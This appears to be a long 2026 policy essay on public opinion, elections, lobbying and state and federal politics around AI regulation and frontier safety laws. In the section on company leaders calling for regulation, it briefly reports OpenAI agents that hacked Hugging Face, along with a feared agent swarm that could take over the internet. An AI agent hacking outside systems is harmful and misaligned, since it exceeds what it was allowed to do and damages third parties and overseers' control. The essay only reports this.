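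Surveys without an experiment give different results. According to *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, earlier research found that workers at risk of automation tend to support compensation but not necessarily investment in skills. Data collected in rich countries in 2024 show that people who fear being replaced by AI are more likely to favor robot taxes and a basic income, and less likely to favor retraining. Surveys and experiments may differ on compensation because workers at risk from older kinds of automation often earned little, and so had other reasons to want benefits. An experiment removes such differences between groups, but it measures only the effect of a few minutes' reading or viewing.

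### Worry about other people's jobs

Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, asked 2,977 Americans to read an article about a food manufacturer that was laying off 20% of its workforce. Some read that machines would replace the workers, while others read a version that gave no reason for the layoffs. They then rated six policies: retraining, financial help for displaced workers, higher taxes on firms, regulation of how firms operate, tariffs and limits on immigration. On average, those who read about the machines did not support government intervention more than those who were given no reason. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.13 standard deviations, so a large effect is unlikely.

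Everyone in the study read about layoffs, so the result does not mean that people are indifferent to them. About three-quarters of respondents supported retraining, and a similar share supported financial help. Learning that machines had caused the layoffs did not change this support. Ladreit offers two explanations. Readers who knew about the machines were more likely to think the firm was justified, and they became more anxious about American jobs in general but not about their own.

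The article's readers had little reason to think it applied to them. The survey took place in August and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and an accountant was unlikely to expect a machine in a food factory to take her job.

Job losses can also lead people to demand policies unrelated to technology. When the article gave no reason for the layoffs, people who had lost a job to robots or foreign competition supported tariffs and immigration limits more than others did. This difference disappeared when the article attributed the layoffs to machines. A campaign that correctly attributes layoffs to AI might therefore weaken support for trade barriers without strengthening support for AI rules.

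Battiston and colleagues tested broader messages about AI and automation on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either no statement or one from a fictitious politician that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. None of the statements noticeably changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs, so the effects probably came from concern about the economy as a whole.

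The content of the message mattered less when people chose specific policies. All three statements slightly increased support for constraints on large technology companies, a measure that combined stronger regulation of AI and social media with breaking up monopolies. In the United States, support rose by 5.6 points after the balanced statement, 3.0 after the pessimistic one and 2.5 after the optimistic one, though only the first increase is clearly distinguishable from chance. If fear about jobs created demand for regulation, the pessimistic statement should have raised support the most. Raising the subject may have had as much influence as predicting job losses.

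About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey, and those who had read different statements no longer differed in their policy preferences. The statements also did not make people more willing to sign a petition.

In the seven-country study *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people who expected AI to affect them personally more strongly preferred rules that promote safety over innovation. Occupation made no difference to support for regulation, and Lundgren and Tallberg suggest this is because people in all kinds of jobs share the concern about displacement. But the study did not ask about that concern directly, and the result would look the same if the concern had no influence on support.

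In an ongoing study, *New Technology, New Employment Threat?*, Grant, Green and Evans use surveys from Britain and the United States to compare how exposure to AI at work and worries about the national economy, the labor market and democracy influence support for AI rules. They chose Britain for its stronger tradition of government intervention in the economy. Their conference abstract reports no results.

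### Using AI and taking orders from it

Using AI can make people less favorable to limits on it. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts. The participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complex text. The researchers encouraged 504 randomly chosen participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

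The people who used ChatGPT did not think their jobs were at greater risk. They were more likely to believe that AI would benefit them and society, and less likely to see it as a danger to humanity or to want the government to restrict its use. They also became more supportive of progressive social policy and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that they expected to gain from AI themselves but thought others would lose through no fault of their own. If so, concern for other workers led them to support a safety net rather than rules on AI.

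The effects of half an hour with the ChatGPT of 2023 are a poor guide to the effects of months of work with a current AI agent. Among American workers surveyed up to the first half of 2026, those who used AI for more hours a week were more afraid of losing their jobs to it, even within the same occupational group. On average, workers put the chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20%. Heavy users may have learned how much of their work AI can do, or people who already felt threatened may have tried harder to master it. The survey did not measure whether this fear increased support for AI rules.

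In February 2023, researchers recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks, and asked whether algorithms should replace people in government decisions such as granting parole or allocating food stamps. A few days later, the workers learned which of two further tasks they would get, one paying $3 and the other $1. Some read that an algorithm had chosen their task, and others that a staff member had. The researchers had actually assigned the tasks at random, and everyone did the same work. Of the 2,375 workers invited, 1,502 answered a final survey, which appeared to come from an unrelated employer.

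Workers assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort. One complained that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally". But their support for algorithms in government did not change. The estimated effect was at most 0.01 points on the scale that combined their answers and was not statistically significant. Even workers the algorithm had turned down for the better-paid task did not become more hostile.

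Information had more influence than experience. Workers classified experts' comments, which were about AI for some workers and about fashion for others. Compared with workers who read about fashion, those who read mostly about AI's risks were 8 percentage points less likely to support using algorithms to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and those who read mostly about its benefits were 12 points more likely. These differences remained four to seven days later. The comments had little effect on views about parole.

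Workers do not appear to automatically turn a grievance about an algorithm into an opinion about public policy. A union could make the connection for them, for example by telling members that no law requires a person to review an automated dismissal. But the experiment involved one short job, so the result may not hold for warehouse workers whose pace is set by software for years. It also measured opinions about algorithms in government, so it would have missed any increase in support for workplace AI rules.

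### When exposed workers expect to gain

Workers in occupations highly exposed to AI may gain or lose from it. A lawyer who uses it to draft contracts twice as fast may take on more clients and earn more, or her firm may need fewer lawyers. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that highly exposed workers in Western Europe tend to expect to benefit. In its survey and experimental data, people in more exposed occupations were less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right.

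This is compatible with the video experiment. Workers see AI as a replacement when they watch a model do their core task without them, but those who use it to finish their reports early see it as a tool. The expectations of this second group could change quickly if their employers started cutting staff.

Redistribution also differs from AI rules. If exposed workers such as lawyers expect AI to raise their pay, they have a reason to oppose a limit on training, because it would delay the better models they hope to use. A translator who feels threatened by AI might favor the same limit to protect her job. Workers who expect to benefit have much less reason to oppose outside audits or incident reports, which would affect them little.

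People who lose their jobs can lose more than pay. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the United States, Denmark and India. Only 26% of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits, while 33% mainly valued the work itself, 23% the company of others and 17% the status. Most would leave if they could keep their full salary as a guaranteed income, but 20% would stay even if offered 120% of their salary. The share who would stay was 21% among white-collar workers and 17% among blue-collar workers.

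Workers who value their jobs for more than the money would not be fully compensated by payments for losing them, so they may have more reason to want rules that preserve those jobs. Jacobs found that when these workers expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, they showed the steepest rise in political pessimism and in the belief that the system is "rigged". These reactions concern political institutions rather than AI developers, and the survey cannot show whether fear of AI caused the pessimism. Jacobs works at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and Google DeepMind supported the survey.

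A belief that the system is rigged could work against regulation. The earlier formula values a rule at *r*(1 − *f*)*g*. If *f* is 0.4 and the cost is 10, a worker who puts the possible harm, *r*, at 50 and the regulator's chance of preventing it, *g*, at 0.5 values the rule at 15 and supports it. If the threat to her job raises *r* to 80 but also convinces her that regulators serve the companies, lowering *g* to 0.2, the value drops to 9.6, which is below the cost, and she no longer supports the rule even though she fears AI more. Ladreit found that people who considered the government efficient were more likely to support all six policies in that survey, which fits the part of this argument about *g*.

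### Which rules the studies measured

Most of this research began with factory robots, and its questions still reflect that. *Automation and AI Research Project*, a research plan by Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, lists eight possible government responses to a firm's new technology. They include social spending, retraining, trade barriers and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, but none would require an AI developer to do anything before releasing a model.

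| Study | Policies measured | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich and Witko | Regulation of AI | Not specified |
| Anelli and colleagues | Automation tax, AI regulation, redistribution | Employers for the tax; not specified for regulation |
| Ladreit | Aid, retraining, taxes on firms, regulation of firms, tariffs, immigration limits | Companies in general |
| Battiston and colleagues | Nine policies, including a robot tax, regulation of AI and social media, and breaking up monopolies | Employers and technology companies |
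| Haslberger and colleagues | Government limits on AI use, social policy | Mainly users of AI |
| Experiment with an algorithmic manager | Use of algorithms in government decisions | Public agencies |
| *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* | Redistribution | No AI company or employer in particular |

None of these studies reports support for required testing, incident reporting or outside audits of frontier models. The nearest measure is support for "AI regulation", which rose in the experiment with the videos. But a worker who has just watched a model do her job may well be thinking of a workplace rule against replacing her, and her answer would count as support even if she had no interest in frontier safety.

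Self-interest may still help some frontier safety rules more than others. Limits on training would slow the arrival of models that can do more jobs, so workers whose jobs are threatened could support them even if they don't fear a catastrophe. Researchers could test this by repeating the video treatment and then asking separately about training limits, outside audits and protection against automated dismissal. If support rose only for training limits and job protection, the coalition would be narrower than answers to the general question about AI regulation suggest.

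### Warnings of catastrophe and concern about present harms

If workers care mainly about their jobs, campaigners' warnings that AI could cause human extinction might draw attention away from that concern. A 2023 essay in Noema magazine made this objection after leading AI experts signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The essay argued that focusing on a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, researchers and the public from more pressing risks, including surveillance, disinformation and an inadequate economic system.

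Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about the harms AI causes now. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits. The warnings of catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about present harms, which already worried people more. Fabrizio Gilardi concluded that public debate about the two kinds of risk "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich.

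The result removes one obstacle to a coalition between workers and campaigners for frontier safety rules. A union member who hears that a frontier model could help a terrorist will probably not worry less about her job. But the two causes may still compete for time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, notes that the experiments do not show how existential warnings affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A legislator may worry equally about pathogens and layoffs but have room for only one AI bill on the committee's calendar.

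## How public demand becomes law, or fails to

By September 2026, large majorities of Americans wanted rules for AI, and Congress had dozens of bills before it. Yet *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. A popular rule can fail because few voters care enough about it, because neither party expects to gain from it, because its opponents have more money, or because one governor or committee chair can stop it.

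### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper explains why business often wins when voters aren't paying attention. He compared fights over the rules for hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about takeovers, so politicians gained little by mastering the subject or defying the managers who understood it. When the managers lobbied, legislators and reporters deferred to their expertise, and the managers mostly got the rules they wanted. But executive pay angered voters, which gave politicians a reason to act against the same managers.

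Much of a frontier safety law is quiet in Culpepper's sense. Millions of people may want "AI safety", but hardly any will check how a law defines a critical safety incident. The definition still matters, since SB 53's was so narrow that it apparently left out the OpenAI hacks of 2026. Developers' lawyers read such definitions closely, and voters are unlikely to complain if a legislator gives way on one.

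If Culpepper is right, rising attention to AI should hurt the companies only on the parts of the issue that voters follow. A company could lose a public fight over a data center and still get its preferred definition of an incident.

### From wanting rules to signing a petition

Battiston and colleagues found that support shrinks when people have to act on it. After giving their views on policy, the 11,418 participants in their experiment could choose one of three Change.org petitions, which called for policies to promote AI and automation, to protect workers from them, or to do both. Almost 43% said they would sign one. At the end of the survey, they could click through to the petition, and only about 3% of the sample signed.

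In a district of 100,000 adults who behaved like these participants, about 64,000 would want politicians to intervene and 43,000 would say they would sign a petition, but only about 3,000 would sign one. Roughly 1,560 would sign the petition for both promoting the technology and protecting workers, 1,080 the one for only protecting workers, and 360 the one for only promoting the technology. Their legislator could see in a poll that most of her constituents want action, but she would find few of their names on the petition for worker protection alone.

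Some of this gap comes from the survey's design. The researchers wanted to put the link right after the question, but the polling company did not allow it, so people had to remember their choice until the end and then go to another site. Some people may also have cared about AI but thought petitions achieve nothing. Because the survey offered no petition on other issues, such as immigration, it can't show that demand for AI policy is weaker than demand for policy on those issues.

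Political messages did not close the gap. The pessimistic message, which raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The optimistic message lowered willingness by 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5. If the people deterred by the balanced message would otherwise have followed through at the usual rate of about 7%, the imaginary district would lose about 240 of its 3,000 signatures. This is only a guess, because the researchers could not link signatures on Change.org to the messages people had read.

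Battiston and colleagues think this explains why politicians had said so little about AI. A politician who raises the subject may change what people want without getting more of them to act.

### Whether 2026 dates the result

The survey ended on November 4, 2024, when neither American party gave AI much attention. Two years later, Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about AI or about holding technology companies accountable. It found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. By some estimates, the 2026 campaigns spent $60 million on these messages, an average of about $440,000 per race.

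Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and refers to a Democratic win as "our victory", so it had an interest in finding a trend. But it makes a fair point that campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them. Their spending is therefore better evidence of what moves voters than survey answers are. The count is also very broad. The most common advertisements linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, although some warned of AI's dangers.

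The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 78% of adult citizens surveyed in February and March 2026 had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. In a Fox News poll that May, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent (Balara (2026), *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

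But people can consider many issues urgent and still base their vote on only one. Alec Tyson of the polling company Ipsos told The Verge that AI was not yet among the issues voters bring up first, according to the news aggregator AI Directory. Smith (2026) likewise writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign.

The silence of politicians is now the most outdated part of Battiston and colleagues' account. The drop in willingness to sign may be outdated too, because it came from people who had no clear opinion about AI's effect on jobs, and there are probably fewer of them now. But nothing that happened in 2026 suggests that the gap between the support people express and their willingness to sign a petition has closed. To find out, someone would have to repeat the experiment, preferably with a petition for outside audits of frontier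 models and one on an unrelated issue for comparison.

### An issue that neither party owns

Political scientists say a party "owns" an issue when voters trust it more than its rival to handle that issue. Owning an issue gives a party a reason to talk about it. On AI, neither party had much of a lead before the midterms. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC's polling center from September 24 to 28. In the survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

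About eight in ten adults in the same survey thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A coalition of unions and safety campaigners would have to combine these two goals, which are about equally popular. But respondents rated each goal separately and did not have to choose between them.

President Trump's record did not give Republicans an advantage either, since 67% disapproved of how he was handling AI (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)). Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was self-driving trucks taking jobs, including his own. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Either fear might lead someone to support AI rules, but Theusch doesn't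 seem to expect anything from politics.

Neither party clearly owns the issue of AI regulation, which could also be an opportunity. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg center argues that either party could gain by convincing the public that it has the right approach. In the center's survey, 65% of respondents, and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump, Democrats and Republicans disagreed less about AI regulation than about any other issue tested. The gap was still 65 points, so an issue that neither party clearly owns can become partisan once a politician's name is attached to it.

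### What a forced choice measures

Groups that want AI rules have published some of the highest figures for public support. One such group, the AI Policy Institute, reported a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In most of the questions, respondents had to choose one of two policies instead of rating each.

| Choice (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | Chose the first | Chose the second |
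|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Local data center with safeguards, or a ban on it | 47% | 38% |

Forced choices are useful because a legislature also has to choose between alternatives, and respondents can't say yes to every proposal. But the result depends on which alternative the pollster offers. In this survey, 63% of voters chose a ban over no regulation, but 21% chose it over mandatory standards, so at least 42% chose the ban in the first case but not the second. A campaigner for a ban could quote the first figure, and an opponent could quote the second.

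The question about data centers works the same way. In it, 57% of respondents chose a ban when the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safeguards. The AI Policy Institute concludes that voters object to data centers without rules, which is true of some voters. But the safeguards covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and worker protection together, so the 19-point drop does not show which of these mattered. A frontier safety campaigner and a union could each cite it as support for their own demands.

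The wording of the options also raised support for the standards. They were described as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, which few people would oppose, while the alternative of no regulation left all responsibility with users. Support was lowest, at 59%, for national security testing of the most capable models, which is closer to what a real law might contain.

In October, Inquire, a firm run by the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt, surveyed about 500 likely voters each in Iowa and Ohio, but did not disclose in its memo who paid for the poll (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*). In both states, 67% said the US should pass "reasonable" safety measures even if it is not always first in the global AI race. Government safety testing before deployment had 85% support in Iowa and 87% in Ohio. The client might have had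 a reason to exaggerate support for regulation, though a Republican pollster has no obvious one. The word "reasonable" also makes the measures in the first question hard to oppose.

Republicans in Iowa preferred safety measures to fewer regulations by 50% to 39%. If about 200 of the Iowans polled were Republicans, the margin of error on that 11-point lead would be about 13 points, so safety measures may not have been ahead. The 18-point lead in Ohio is more reliable. Inquire reports a margin of error of 4.4 points for each state as a whole, which is what a simple random sample of that size would have. The Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Maryland survey of 500 people in each of Iowa's congressional districts, reports 5.5 to 6 points, using a formula that accounts for weighting.

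More than seven in ten voters in both states also told Inquire that they would be more likely to back a Senate candidate who supports AI safety. This finding is the most likely to interest a candidate, but it deserves the least weight. A loyal Democrat can say she is "more likely" to vote for a Democrat who supports AI safety even if she was certain to vote for that candidate anyway. The question also includes nothing else about the candidate, whereas real candidates have positions on issues such as taxes and abortion. As with the petitions, the number of people who say they will act is a poor guide to how many will.

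Annenberg, which had no bill to promote, still found that 65% wanted more regulation and 8% thought there was too much. The sponsors probably exaggerated the size of a real majority. None of these polls measured how many voters would abandon a candidate they otherwise liked if she opposed a frontier safety bill.

### What bills lose on the way

California's SB 1047 passed both chambers by wide margins in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. But SB 53, the disclosure law he signed a year later, has the same computing threshold, so the size of the models is unlikely to have been his decisive objection. He could reply that people expect less protection from a disclosure law.

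The two bills differ more in what they require of developers. SB 1047 would have required them to hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut down their models, and the Attorney General could have sued over severe harm. Large technology companies and investors lobbied against it. Outsiders can't tell whether they persuaded Newsom or he already agreed with them. The legislature could have overridden his veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it has not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

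After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academic experts to recommend an approach. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, based SB 53 on their report. An earlier version of SB 53 required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. Surveys suggest that outside audits are among the more popular ways to check AI companies, but few voters probably noticed the change.

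Something similar happened to New York's RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul agreed to sign it on condition that legislators amend it afterwards, as New York governors can, and the amendments removed the ban and cut the penalties. Refusing to sign any version might have drawn criticism from voters, but a governor who signs a weaker law can tell them that she has regulated AI, and very few will compare it with the bill the legislature first passed.

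These histories fit Culpepper's account well. Public demand may have helped both states pass some law, while people voters were not watching decided how much it would require. But the governors also had a legitimate reason to make the two laws similar, since companies would otherwise have to follow different rules in each state.

### Preemption

Opponents of state AI laws have tried to remove them all at once. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. According to the Center for American Progress Action, a liberal advocacy group that opposed it, the moratorium would have covered state and local laws on frontier risk, algorithms and data centers, but not laws that made AI easier to adopt. The moratorium's supporters put it in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other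 bills need 60 votes to end debate.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, but the opposition was less united than that margin suggests. A compromise between Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had just collapsed, and once it was clear that the moratorium would lose, Cruz and other supporters had no reason to go on record for it. Many opponents were concerned about children's safety online, musicians' control over imitations of their voices, or states' rights. Most of them had no particular interest in frontier models, but defeating the moratorium also protected frontier safety laws.

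A coalition against a bill is easier to build than one for it, because its members need to agree only that the bill is bad. Warehouse workers, parents and AI safety researchers could all oppose the moratorium without deciding which state laws mattered most, which they would have had to do to write a law together.

After another attempt in Congress failed, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act later that month.

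The White House may have more influence over Republican states. It told Utah Republicans that it categorically opposed an AI safety bill there, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). In Florida, an AI "bill of rights" failed even though Governor Ron DeSantis, who opposes preemption, had promoted it. A state legislator who depends on Trump's supporters may drop a bill before any court considers it.

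Polls suggest that most voters would let states regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, half of respondents would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar them from regulating AI. In the Annenberg survey, 52% wanted the federal government rather than the states to take the lead. The two results are compatible because someone can prefer a federal law and still want their state's law to stand until there is one.

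Newer proposals offer new rules for AI companies in exchange for preempting state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, presented the Great American AI Act, the draft that Roll Call described as a three-year preemption of state laws. It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate's draft, which includes a power to block unsafe models, would also impose a duty of care on AI companies, as Stan reported.

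Such a trade could divide the groups that defeated the moratorium. Those concerned only with frontier risk might accept three years without state laws on AI development, because twice-yearly audits are more than SB 53 requires. Those that rely on states for other protections would get little in return and would have to trust Congress not to extend the freeze.

### Campaign money

AI companies' executives and investors also tried to influence who would write the laws, mainly through super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The biggest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First,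 has significant backing from Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

More than a quarter of that went to one Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him, but he finished second. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a lower figure of $21.3 million for the combined spending.

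The model for this kind of spending was a cryptocurrency super PAC that raised a huge fund before the 2024 elections and used it to punish candidates who favored regulation. Spending millions to defeat one candidate can be worthwhile if it leads a hundred others to avoid the subject. It is unclear whether Bores' defeat will have that effect. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not choose an opponent of regulation, and the side that favored safeguards had more money. But a legislator considering a bill like the RAISE Act will have noticed that sponsoring one can bring $8 million in attack ads, and she can't be sure that anyone will spend $15 million to defend her.

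After the primaries, the networks became much more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. Money can't do much to change the result in a safe seat, but it can earn the gratitude of someone about to enter Congress. This suggests a return to quiet politics, with the companies trying to influence members after the election instead of voters before it.

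Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, their most on any competitive race, to support the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Many of the Democrats favored by the AI and cryptocurrency lobbies had also lost in Illinois' March primaries, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

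However, most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, including those backed by the side that wants stronger safeguards. It was a very good year for Democrats, so we can't tell from the results how much was due to anger at AI companies and how much to anger at Trump. The money may still have persuaded some legislators not to introduce bills, but nobody can count those cases.

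### Data centers at the ballot box

On November 3, 2026, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. This is the clearest case of Americans acting on their hostility to AI companies, because they voted on the issue itself rather than on a candidate. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress. Several winners raised the issue in their victory speeches. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, said, "I do not work for data centers" (Hendrix, 2026, *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*).

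A data center is visible, has an address and may affect the neighbors' electricity bills, so people know what they are voting against. They can't respond the same way to a safety incident at a developer if it goes unreported. Salience also seems to have affected how Congress spent its time. In mid-September, the House was preparing to vote on a bill to shield residents from data center costs, while nobody expected a vote on regulating AI soon (St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*).

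The industry's own bills can also stall. The House Judiciary Committee dropped the Protect American AI Act, which would have limited lawsuits over data centers' environmental reviews, after the Republican Thomas Massie said he would vote against it "because no industry deserves special treatment under the law" (Daily Caller News Foundation). Bills can fail at many steps, which makes existing law hard to change. In Congress, that mostly helps developers, since no federal frontier safety law is in force, but it also makes it harder for the industry to get Congress to override state laws.

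Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. By the morning after the election, they had gained at least seven Senate seats, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). If they lost none of their own seats, seven gains would give them 54 senators, six short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so 258 House Democrats would need at least 32 Republicans to join them, and 54 Democratic senators would need at least 13.

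Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and his executive order shows how much he wants to limit state AI laws. A frontier safety bill that he would sign is therefore likely to preempt them. Democrats would have to decide whether federal audits or a power to block unsafe models are worth giving up state laws. Voters' rejection of the data centers does not show whether they would support that trade.

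## What happens when AI companies themselves call for regulation

In 2026, some of the most prominent people asking governments to restrain frontier AI were the heads of the companies that build it. They are well placed to describe the risks because they see their models first and can read test results that outsiders cannot. But most Americans doubt that AI companies act responsibly, and a voter who thinks a company puts profit before safety may wonder what it would gain from a rule it supports. A company's endorsement could therefore make a frontier AI safety rule harder to pass.

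### From a cautious letter to an outline of a law

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that they wanted mechanisms for future coordination and were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) called the letter careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signers had the regulatory climate in mind. The government had recently restricted new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

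Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on September 12, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, partly because AI was speeding up AI development. He also pointed to the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet. He wanted developers to let in outside evaluators, democratic governments to work with industry to limit the pace, and the United States to seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

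*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the direction. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the companies, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases, but he still opposes a general pause. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people.

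Company leaders had asked for regulation before. Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, and in June 2026 Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026). But they had been reluctant to sign open letters that demanded limits on AI development. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the heads of the major AI companies signed a 2023 statement on AI risk, which did not call for any restrictions. Musk was the only one of them to sign that year's letter demanding a pause.

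### Bootleggers and Baptists

In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle explained how one rule can have both sincere and self-interested supporters. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers could share their profits with politicians who voted for it.

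Yandle's account helps explain why a rule passes, but not whether the rule is good. Self-interest is often easier to find in a law's details than in its stated purpose. When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, environmentalists wanted cleaner power plants, and eastern producers of high-sulfur coal wanted to keep plants from switching to cleaner western coal. Congress required new plants to remove a percentage of the sulfur no matter which coal they burned, which took away much of western coal's advantage.

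A company can be both Baptist and bootlegger. Amodei may believe everything he writes about swarms of agents and also run a company that can afford auditors more easily than its challengers can. Since nobody can observe his motives, asking who would bear the cost of each proposal is more useful than guessing at them.

### Who would bear the cost

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that compliance costs are fixed, so large developers can absorb them but makers of small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $25 million a year, for example, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 5% for one that earns $500 million.

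Exempting small companies, as SB 53 does from its heavier duties, is the best answer to the charge that large AI companies want regulation to hold back smaller rivals. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that rules should be lighter for smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. Anthropic has also proposed civil penalties tied to global revenue (Quartz), so the largest companies would face the largest penalties.

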